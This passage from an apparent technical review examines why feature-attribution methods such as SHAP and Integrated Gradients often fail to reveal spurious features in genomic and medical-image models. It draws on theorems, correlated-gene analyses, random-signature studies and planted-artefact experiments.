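- The attribution method is complete and linear. Marginal SHAP, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients all qualify under mild conditions.
- The feature is continuous, and some of the baseline data lie outside the small range that the developer is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

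A model with a single gene shows why the theorem holds. The patient's value is 5, the baseline is a single sample with a value of 0, and the developer wants to know what the model does between 4 and 6.

| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 4 | Output at 5 (patient) | Output at 6 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

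Completeness means the attribution is the output at 5 minus the output at 0. Model A has the same attribution as B, although only B responds to the gene near the patient, and a different attribution from C, which behaves identically to A there. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such models for any pair of behaviours by keeping the function unchanged near the patient and adjusting its slope further away until the attribution has the desired value.

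The paper applies this to identifying "spurious features", for example whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a prediction. Its definition covers only whether the output responds to the feature. Even if attributions could detect such a response, the developer would still have to find out whether it was an error, as the suppressor example shows.

The theorem is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data may not resemble the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by studying a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For one particular input and a range of baselines, they prove that the sign of the attribution does not match the direction in which the output is moving between 25% and 50% of the time.

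They also ran experiments on five tables of data, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and the age of abalone, and on three sets of small images. For each data set they trained ten networks and examined 20 test cases per network. Average accuracies were 80% to 100% on the four classification tables and 80% to 99% on the images. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. They counted a network as sensitive to a feature if its output varied more than in 80% of comparable trials. They then tried 40 cutoffs for how large an attribution had to be to count as a sign of sensitivity.

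SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple gradients and LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum value, and the researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline would work better.

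These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of a small change in one feature. They are less relevant to a courier's delay, which shifts hundreds of genes at once by larger amounts. The image experiments are even less relevant to that problem, since few developers need to know the effect of slightly brightening one pixel.

The theorem also has limits. All the methods in the experiments recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient always gives the right answer, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. A developer who knows more about the data or the training algorithm may be able to rule out the problematic models, and repeatedly querying the model can answer the question directly. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though the researchers expect a similar result.

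The developer in the theorem also sees only one patient's attributions. Attributions for two more patients, at 4 and 6, would have distinguished model A from model B. Both patients would score 2 under model A, but they would score 1 and 3 under model B. When a model is a sum of separate functions, plotting a gene's attributions against its activity in many patients recovers the shape of that gene's function. Interactions between genes complicate this, but attributions from many patients can still contain information that one patient's attributions do not.

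### Dividing credit among correlated genes

Suppose two genes have identical values in every patient and either one is enough to predict the label. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, compare two common ways of training a linear model on such twins. Lasso regression penalises the total size of the weights and puts all the weight on one twin. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and divides the weight equally. The two models make the same predictions, but their attributions differ. If the twins together contribute 1 point, the scores are:

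| Method | Lasso: gene 1 and gene 2 | Ridge: gene 1 and gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Loss of predictive value when one gene is left out and the model retrained | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Largest gain in predictive value from adding the gene to any set of genes | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a gene that the lasso model does not use. Leaving genes out one at a time makes both twins look worthless, because each can replace the other. The measures in the last two rows depend on the data and the type of model, so they can't show which twin a particular trained model uses.

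This matters for artefacts because genes that respond to storage tend to rise and fall together. If the 400 degradation genes in the invented example carried nearly the same information, a lasso model could assign most of the 4.0 points to a handful of them, which would then top the list. A ridge model would spread the points over all 400, so none would stand out. Yet both models could rely on storage equally and fail equally badly at the new hospital.

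Rankings of correlated features can also change when a developer retrains a model on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. It also proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and place every feature above or below every other. If two features are interchangeable, either order can be equally likely after retraining.

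The imbalance in importance between two correlated features depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, so whichever feature happens to be chosen early leaves less for the other to explain. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis, the favoured feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. This ratio is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

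Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced ranking reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable features then tie. This makes a gene list more reproducible but doesn't make a shared artefact easier to see. If all 25 models learned to use storage time, each of the 400 degradation genes would still average about 0.01.

### How the baseline changes the answer

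In the invented example, the 4.0 points from degradation depend on using the average healthy sample as the baseline. If the developer compares each patient with the average patient, the degradation genes score about zero, because the other patients' blood waited just as long. The genuine genes average zero too. The model still relies on storage as much as before. Comparing patients with healthy samples that had waited equally long would leave the genuine genes at 0.10 and reduce the degradation genes to zero. The difference between the scores from the two healthy baselines would reveal the artefact, but the developer would need records of storage times to choose the matched samples.

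*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the mathematical properties of SHAP single out the Shapley formula only after someone has chosen v, the rule for calculating the output when some features are missing. These properties therefore do not determine which baseline is right.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) approaches the choice by asking what a score of zero should mean. A gene might count as irrelevant if it has no association with the disease, if it adds no information once the other genes are known, or if removing it does not make the best possible prediction worse. It might also count as irrelevant if the model's output never responds to it, or if changing it in the body would not affect the disease. These definitions often give different results. The suppressor x₂ has no association with the disease but adds information once x₁ is known. Each of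 the twin genes is associated with the disease but adds no information once the other is known.

A score of zero may not mean that the model ignores a gene. If the output rises and then falls by the same amount between the baseline and the patient, the positive and negative gradients cancel and Integrated Gradients gives zero. Shapley values can cancel in a similar way when a gene raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others. Raskutti and colleagues describe this limit but do not claim that such cancellation is common.

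A feature can also get credit when it adds no predictive information beyond the other features. Suppose one gene affects a second, the second affects a third, and only the third affects the disease directly. Once a model includes the third gene, the first doesn't improve its predictions. But a version of SHAP that divides up predictive performance still gives the first gene credit, because it averages over combinations of genes, including some without the third.

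To see how much these differences matter in practice, Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to a random forest that distinguishes ductal from lobular breast tumours. The data, from the public Cancer Genome Atlas, covered 461 tumours and 300 features: the activity of 150 genes and the levels of 100 microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) and 50 proteins. The model had an AUC of 0.77 in cross-validation.

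The methods differed most in whether they concentrated importance on a few features or, like simple correlation, spread it over many. This difference accounted for about 80% of the variation between eleven of the methods. The twelfth, which scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any combination of features, gave all 300 features a score of zero. The researchers attribute this to the strong correlations in the data, where the typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match.

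The rankings of individual features also depended on the method. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin high importance because the predicted probability changed sharply at certain levels of the protein. Knockoffs, a method that tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, gave no evidence that beta-catenin did. One microRNA showed the opposite pattern. Its importance was high under knockoffs and lasso, although the model's average prediction hardly changed with its level.

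Some of this disagreement arises because the methods were not all applied to the same model. Correlation, lasso and knockoffs use only the data, not the random forest, and several other methods relied on a separately trained model. That may be an advantage for a biologist looking for genes to study, who wants to know which genes matter in the data. But a developer looking for errors needs to know what the trained model does, and a method that never uses the model can't reveal that it has learned to use storage time.

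## Why a list of important genes is hard to judge

Even accurate attributions help reveal a model's error only if someone notices that the model relies on the wrong features. Weinberger and colleagues argued that people can often spot this with images but can't readily do so with individual genes.

A heat map of a chest X-ray is easier to judge than a list of genes. Pixels have positions, so hundreds of highlighted pixels can form a single patch, and the viewer can see whether that patch is on the lungs. The viewer also knows from everyday life that a printed letter, like the left and right markers in DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps, can't be a sign of disease.

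These advantages apply only to errors tied to a particular place in the image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly darker images, a model could recognise the hospital by how dark the lungs look, and the heat map would look reassuring because it highlights the lungs. Some errors in image models are therefore as hard to see as errors in genomic models.

A gene list has no meaningful layout, since neighbouring genes have similar scores but may have nothing else in common. Even a specialist knows only a fraction of the genes well, and many genes have several roles in several tissues, so it is hard to tell when a gene's presence on the list is absurd.

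Researchers therefore often look the genes up in the literature. *Synergistic Drug Combination Prediction by Integrating Multi-omics Data in Deep Learning Models* (2018) does this for a model that predicts which pairs of cancer drugs work well together. The selected features included the activity of 2 genes, mutations in 25 and the number of copies of 14, and the paper found published links between many of these genes and drug resistance or sensitivity. It cites work linking one gene, SPP1, to drug sensitivity in three cancers and to tumour growth and spread in eleven others. A gene with that many links would look like a sensible choice in almost any cancer model, including a faulty one.

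### Nearly every gene has a link to cancer

Published links between genes and cancer are easy to find. In *Every gene can (and possibly will) be associated with cancer* (2022), de Magalhães found that of the 17,371 human genes with at least one paper in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, 15,233 (87.7%) have a paper that mentions cancer. Of the 4,186 genes with more than 100 papers, all but three do. In a list of 20 genes drawn at random from the 17,371, an average of 17 or 18 would have a paper that mentions cancer.

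De Magalhães points out that a mention is weak evidence. A careful specialist reviewing a leukaemia model would want papers on leukaemia or on the drug in question, and fewer genes would pass that test. But nearly any list of genes includes many with known links to cancer, so finding them among a model's top genes can't help to separate sound models from faulty ones.

However, the genes without a cancer paper include an unusually large number of smell receptors and genes for defence against microbes. A cancer model with twenty smell receptors at the top of its list would look odd to most biologists.

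### Random genes that predict survival

A gene list may seem more convincing if the genes also predict what happens to patients. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning. Many researchers had measured how a biological process, such as wound healing or a shortage of oxygen, changes the activity of a set of genes. They had then shown that this set, or signature, predicted the survival of breast cancer patients, and concluded that the process matters in human breast cancer.

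Venet and colleagues first tried three signatures with no obvious connection to cancer. One reflected how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, another reflected which part of the body a skin cell comes from, and the third reflected how social defeat affects the brains of mice. All three significantly predicted survival in a group of 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

The team then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Eleven signatures predicted survival less well than the median random set. Only 18 did better than the best 5% of random sets (the figures in the abstract imply 19). More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes significantly predicted survival.

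The main reason is that fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of a large share of all genes is related to growth. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes whose activity follows that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA, across 36 healthy tissues. In the breast tumours, this index correlated with 58% of the measured genes. Adjusting the data for the index removed most of the signatures' predictive power, though a few still predicted survival well. When the team shuffled the index among patients before the adjustment, the signatures kept their power, so the adjustment had not damaged the data. Removing the known cell-division genes from a stem-cell signature did not remove the growth signal, because its other genes carried much of the same information.

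Cell division does affect survival, so these signatures were not relying on an artefact. But a laboratory artefact such as storage time also changes the activity of thousands of genes. If storage time were correlated with the label, many unrelated sets of genes could predict the label, and a biologist could find a plausible explanation for each.

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that the three unrelated signatures had only modest effects, with hazard ratios (the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8. They also objected that Venet's team had counted a signature as predictive whether high activity was linked to better or worse outcomes, although a biological theory normally predicts which, and had tested these three signatures on only one group of patients.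 When Liu and colleagues tried the mouse signature on other groups, the hazard ratios were about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, close to 1, which means no effect. Their own 17-gene signature did much better, ranking 2nd, 12th and 2nd against 1,000 random sets in three analyses.

These are good reasons not to take the mouse signature seriously as a predictor, but they weaken the main comparison less. Venet and colleagues had repeated that comparison in a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. Liu and colleagues also ran their new tests only on HER2-positive tumours, which are a minority of breast cancers and, by their own account, one in which the early signatures do not work. They also made the comparison with 1,000 random sets one of their own criteria for a valid signature. Neither team tried to identify the good signatures by reading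 the gene names.

### Equally accurate models with different gene lists

There may be no single set of genes that a good model ought to use, so a reader may not be able to judge a gene list by comparing it with such a set. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained 10,000 logistic regression models with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using the activity of 1,000 genes in samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Bensmail divided the patients into training and test sets in 100 different ways and trained one model at each of 100 penalty strengths for each division, so the models within a division differed only in the strength of the penalty.

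The attributions changed gradually with the penalty. In each division, a clustering algorithm separated the models into a strongly penalised group and a weakly penalised group. Mean accuracy was 98.4% overall and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the groups, which agreed on about 99% of predictions. But some genes ranked high in only one group. The table gives the percentage of divisions in which a gene was among each group's 50 most important.

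| Gene | Strong penalty | Weak penalty | Evidence from other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMGCS2 | 73% | 0% | Lower in colorectal tumours |
| TCEAL2 | 100% | 29% | Lower in one type of kidney cancer |
| PRAME | 90% | 29% | Present in many tumours but few normal tissues |
| CCK | 2% | 87% | No matched comparison found |
| CHGA | 0% | 64% | Lower in prostate tumours |
| TFF2 | 0% | 47% | Lower in stomach cancer, higher in colorectal cancer |

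Models at the two ends of the penalty range shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. The strongly penalised models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 divisions.

Looking up the genes would not show which list to prefer, because both contain genes with independent links to cancer. Bensmail found a difference by returning to the data. Of the 12 genes most typical of the strong penalty, 10 separated tumours from normal tissue in the same direction at most of the 30 sites that had enough samples. Only 5 of the 12 genes most typical of the weak penalty did. Several of the others pointed in opposite directions at different sites, as genes that mark a particular tissue might. The names alone would not have revealed this, and one sequence that was in the top 50 under both penalties in every division has only a database number, ENSG00000280178.

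Researchers often try a range of penalties and average the attributions to get a more stable list. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each did this with ten penalties across a commonly searched range. HMGCS2 was in none of the 50 lists. For 43 of the researchers, the averaged list combined genes typical of the two ends of the penalty range more fully than any single model they had used, so it did not describe a model whose accuracy anyone had tested.

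The averaged list also depended on which penalties a researcher tried. In another simulation, each researcher made one list by averaging over a range of mostly strong penalties and another by averaging over a range of weak ones. The two sets of models differed in accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, and their top-ten lists shared an average of 6.8 genes. When the researchers first set aside 25 genes that were important at both ends of the penalty range, as they might if they regarded these as known biology, the top tens shared only 2.4. Averaging over models retrained with the same settings, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, would not reveal this dependence.

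Some kinds of model vary less. Gradient-boosted trees that differed only in their random seed gave nearly the same attributions, and their list included most of the genes typical of models with the strong penalty. Most runs of a neural network also agreed, but in a few the SHAP scores were in the opposite direction.

The disagreement was much greater when Bensmail reconstructed a 2021 study in which Lewis and Kemp predicted resistance to radiation from gene activity in 915 tumours. Bensmail retrained the model on 20 random selections of the patients. The AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883 and averaged 0.813, whereas Lewis and Kemp had reported 0.85. Two retrained models typically shared about 9 of their top 50 genes. Two random lists of 50 from the 22,835 genes would share only about 0.1 on average, so the overlap was far greater than chance, but more than 80% of each list was still different.

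Each model had its own test patients, so the lists might have differed because the patients did. To check this, Bensmail explained one model's predictions for two separate groups of 40 patients and found that about 47 of the top 50 genes were the same. For two models tested on the same 40 patients, the top-50 lists shared only about 10 genes. Averaging over all 20 models gave a new list of 50 genes. The closest single model had 23 of them in its own top 50, and none of them was in the top 50 of every model. A second, independently processed version of the data gave similar results. The averaged list is Bensmail's reconstruction, not the one that Lewis and Kemp published.

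These results come from one author, who discloses patent applications on the method, and they can't show how common such disagreement is. Correlated genes are a likely cause, but Bensmail does not claim to have established this. As with the lasso and ridge models, the attributions may still be correct despite the disagreement. But a developer can't treat a missing or unfamiliar gene as a sign of error, because equally accurate models differ in the same way.

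### How much redundancy there is

In *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise 33 types of cancer from 16,335 genes in 9,680 samples. They ranked the genes for each prediction by Integrated Gradients, then replaced genes with their average values to see which ones the model needed. For a logistic regression model with 93.2% balanced accuracy, the top 49 genes were enough to keep a prediction the same, but they were not necessary. The researchers estimated that they would have to remove the top 817 genes to seriously damage the prediction.

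They also tried keeping only random genes. Any 800 or so were enough for good performance, even when the researchers excluded the genes ranked most important. Cancers from different organs differ in many genes, so this task is probably more redundant than predicting drug response. Still, a list of 49 top genes in such a model leaves out hundreds of others that could support the same predictions, and some of those might carry an artefact.

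Bontonou and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew which groups of genes distinguished each class. Models were at least 99.5% accurate on these data, but not all their top genes came from the right groups. With logistic regression, the ranking recovered 72% of the relevant genes when each group belonged to only one class, and 43% when groups could overlap, as biological pathways do. A sound model can therefore give high ranks to many genes that look out of place.

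Randomness in training can also reorder a list. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, trained neural networks to recognise influenza infection in human lung cells from their proteins, lipids and other small molecules. When they repeated the training with different random starting weights, a molecule that ranked among the most important in one run could fall below the median in another, even though every network trained to distinguish infected from uninfected cells did so perfectly on held-out samples.

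Different runs might have picked different molecules with the same function. To test this, Claborne and colleagues looked up the biological functions associated with each run's top molecules. The top ten functions also tended to differ between runs, so a reader looking only for a biological theme could have reached a different conclusion after each run. The data set had only 60 samples, and larger ones might give more stable results. The researchers recommend training several networks and looking at how much each molecule's rank varies.

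### Language models as readers of gene lists

Biologists can now give a gene list to a language model trained on far more papers than any person could read. One danger is that the model will produce an explanation for any list. *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on sets of genes with a known shared function, the same sets with half the genes replaced at random, and entirely random sets. The instructions told the models to answer "System of unrelated proteins" if they had no confidence in a name for the set's function.

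GPT-4 gave no function for 87% of the random gene sets. Similarly, enrichment analysis, the standard statistical method, found no significant shared function in 85% of them. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct named functions for random sets with unjustified confidence. For the half-random sets, enrichment analysis usually still reported a function, but GPT-4 gave lower confidence.

Hu and colleagues also had four scientists check 403 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about 20 gene sets from real experiments. The scientists could verify every fact in 354 of them (88%). Most of the rest were speculation about what a gene might do, and some assigned a gene to the wrong function.

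These models are old, and newer ones are probably better at declining to answer. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) asked language models multiple-choice gene questions whose correct choice was "no right answer". Larger and more recent models tended to choose it more often, but their performance differed between questions about a gene's alternative names and questions about its chromosome.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had to select genes from a table of experimental results. When the researchers reworded one request, Gemini chose almost entirely different genes, with an overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.74 for ChatGPT and 1 for Claude. But in a ranking task, Claude returned 20 genuine-looking gene identifiers per run that were not in the table.

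Language models can still be useful to biologists. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025) reports a human evaluation of 25 cases, in which a language model's summaries were rated at least as informative as enrichment results 92% of the time. But the evaluation compared how informative the descriptions were, and a description of a gene list can be informative even if the model that produced the list is unsound.

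Recognising an artefact is also harder than declining to name random genes, because the genes an artefact affects are often not random. The Ficoll method, for instance, removes particular types of white blood cell from a sample, so the affected genes would include many that those cells share. A language model might correctly report that the genes belong to a certain type of immune cell, and a reader could easily mistake this for a discovery about leukaemia.

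### What experts and laboratory tests can add

Experts do recognise some genes at once. XIST is highly active in most women's cells and almost silent in men's, so a biologist who saw it at the top of a list would suspect that the model was using the patient's sex. Implausible features also helped alert researchers to problems with the cancer microbiome classifiers mentioned earlier. An expert who knows which genes respond to storage might spot that problem too, if enough of those genes ranked near the top.

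The evidence that people struggle with gene lists is indirect, because none of these studies asked specialists to distinguish lists produced by sound models from those produced by faulty ones. The results support the claim that this task is "much more difficult" than with images, but they don't show how often a specialist would fail.

Laboratory experiments have also supported some findings from attributions. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* (Li, Aziz and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that predict how cells behave, describes the ProteinTalks project, whose researchers measured how cells' proteins respond to drugs and used SHAP to interpret a model of these responses. The scores identified the protein AKR1C3 as a possible contributor to drug resistance. The researchers then reduced AKR1C3 in cells with siRNA, short pieces of RNA that suppress a chosen gene, and the results supported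 the prediction.

Li and colleagues treat this as an exception that depended on unusually rich data and on the laboratory test. They do not regard SHAP scores as evidence of a mechanism, and they warn that correlated genes and batch effects can make attributions misleading. They also distinguish explanations that only sound plausible from those that pass a test. For example, changing a gene that an explanation identifies as a driver should have the predicted effect.

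Finding a drug target is also a different task from debugging. The search succeeds if one gene on the list matters, but a developer debugging a model has to find out whether it relies on anything it shouldn't. In the invented example with 400 degradation genes, each of the top 20 genes could have passed a laboratory test, and the model would still have failed at the new hospital.

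## Experiments that plant a known error and try to find it

Successes like the chest X-ray markers include only errors that somebody found. In ordinary data, nobody can count the errors that heat maps missed, because nobody knows what they are. These successes therefore can't establish that images are the easy case, which is how Weinberger and colleagues treat them.

Researchers can test an explanation method by planting a known error. They add an artefact, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class, train a model, and confirm that it relies on the artefact. Then they check whether an explanation of the model reveals this reliance. They usually also train a model that doesn't rely on the artefact, because a tool that gives the same warning about both models is no use.

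A tool can be good at confirming a suspected error but poor at helping anyone discover an unsuspected one. A researcher who planted a tag can choose images that contain it and check whether the heat map highlights it. A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, or may see a highlighted tag and not realize that it matters.

### The first tests, on birds and dogs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put photographs of birds on sky backgrounds and photographs of dogs on bamboo forest backgrounds. The network they trained could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. For all 15 attribution methods they tested, the heat map of a complete picture looked much like the heat map of its background alone, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical.

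The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a model that relied on the background, the median rating was 2 with simple gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image) and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a sound model, the medians were 4, 4 and 3.

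Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heat maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected other defective models more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. Users can't rely on wrong predictions to spot a model that has learned a confounder, because its predictions are mostly right until the data change.

### Tags, stripes and blur in X-rays

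Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, moved on to medical images and to errors that the user does not know about. Their models sorted X-rays of children's hands into five categories of bone maturity, graded knee X-rays for arthritis, and classified photographs of ten dog breeds. In each data set they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in one class only. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared only on hand X-rays of children in the pre-puberty category.

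A model trained on such data might still ignore the tag, so the team measured its reliance with a "spurious score":

score = P(the model assigns x with the artefact to class j, given that it does not assign x without the artefact to class j)

Here x is an image without the artefact and j is the class in which the team planted it. Suppose a model places 200 untagged X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 180 of them into pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

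They then compared heat maps in three ways. The first measure, for a known error, compares the spurious model's heat map of an image containing the artefact with an ideal map that highlights only the artefact, and higher similarity is better. The "cause-for-concern" measure compares the spurious and normal models' heat maps for an image without the artefact. If these look alike, a developer who sees only such images will get no warning. The "false alarm" measure makes the same comparison for an image with the artefact. If these look alike, the heat maps can't show which model relies on the artefact.

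The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. On the paper's scale, similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Tag: Guided Backprop | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Blur: Guided Backprop |
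|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known error (high is good) | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.51 |

The methods could confirm a known tag and did similarly with stripes, but they largely missed the blur. The figures for blur are less certain than those for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison between the spurious model's heat maps and the ideal.

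Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that heat maps give no warning of an unknown tag. Their results clearly support this only for Guided Backprop. With the other three methods, the two models' heat maps were only weakly similar, so the maps did differ. But a developer usually has no second model, known to be normal, for comparison. Two sound models trained from different random weights might also produce different heat maps.

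The false alarms are more troubling, because even the normal models' heat maps tended to highlight the tag. In the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag, compared with 0.71 for the model that did rely on it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on it.

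Guided Backprop was the best method at highlighting a known tag but also gave the most false alarms, and the 2020 study suggests why. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers, Guided Backprop's heat maps hardly changed. The maps must depend largely on the image and the lower layers, so they can look convincing whatever the upper layers have learned.

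The 2022 study also tested two tools that don't score pixels. With TCAV, the user collects examples of a concept, such as images with hospital tags, and measures how strongly the model's output responds to it. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and stripes when the user tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But it was less reliable at detecting blur, and its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, did not reveal reliance on an artefact the user hadn't tested for. The second tool ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a model that relied on the tag, more of the top-ranked images had tags, but only when the prediction was for a tagged image.

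Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments. When the researchers tried this, the software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then recruited 200 people to rate models that recognise dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned only half the groups that a model might rely on an artefact. The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. The table gives the median ratings.

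| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. Its median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with none, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and showing influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group had a median below 3 for the spurious model.

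These results show that making an error visible in a heat map is not enough to make people reject the model, even when the pictures are of dog breeds, which most people find easier to judge than X-rays. They don't show how well a radiologist would do with a medical model.

### When only the artefact can predict the label

In most of these experiments, the model could have used both the artefact and the real object. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the bird and dog photographs from the 2020 study and found that it could classify both the animals alone and the backgrounds alone. So a heat map that highlighted a bird would not necessarily be wrong.

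They solved this by making the artefact the only usable clue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered every photograph with a positive label by blurring part of it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A model that used only the birds would be right half the time, so one with 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration.

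Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of those 70, they calculated what share of the total attribution fell on the altered part of the image, counting positive and negative scores alike. The share should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image.

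The failure was partial, because a typical pixel in the altered region received about three times as much attribution as one outside it, so a viewer might still have looked in the right place. But the results varied greatly between types of alteration. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though the missing watermark was the whole reason for the prediction in photographs with negative labels.

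SHAP assigned less attribution to fainter watermarks, although making an artefact fainter should not affect its attribution as long as the model still relies on it. The other methods showed no consistent trend. Developers most need help with artefacts that are hard to see. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Serena Booth, one of the researchers, gives image resolution as an example of a clue that a network could use but a person might never notice.

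Zhou and colleagues found a more complete failure in text. They randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have been using these words. Some people interpret a network's attention weights, internal numbers that determine how much each word contributes to its summary of a review, as attributions. Over 11 training runs, the altered words received an average of 10.3% of the attention, compared with their 7.9% share of the text. A different type of network, which first selects a few words and then predicts only from those, selected mostly the altered words.

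### Studies with more favourable results

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more encouraging conclusion with chest X-rays. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images and left the negative images alone. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportions. The AUC rose with that proportion, reaching almost 1 at 100%. Anyone who judged the models by AUC would therefore have preferred the most faulty ones.

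The team scored each heat map by the share of the artefact's pixels that ranked in the top 10% of all pixels by attribution. They also measured how much the heat map changed when they removed the artefact. For both measures, they used only images in which the artefact changed the model's prediction, so they could be sure the model relied on it.

SHAP and a model called Attri-Net performed best, and the researchers consider both suitable for finding when a model relies on artefacts. SHAP detected the tag very well but had trouble with the bright lines. The version they used scores patches of pixels, and a small tag fits inside a patch, but a long, thin line does not. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way that a person could easily interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backprop highlighted the artefact about equally whether or not the model had learned to use it.

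Attri-Net is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from the maps with logistic regression. A developer could build one, but a hospital that has bought another model can't use Attri-Net to inspect that model.

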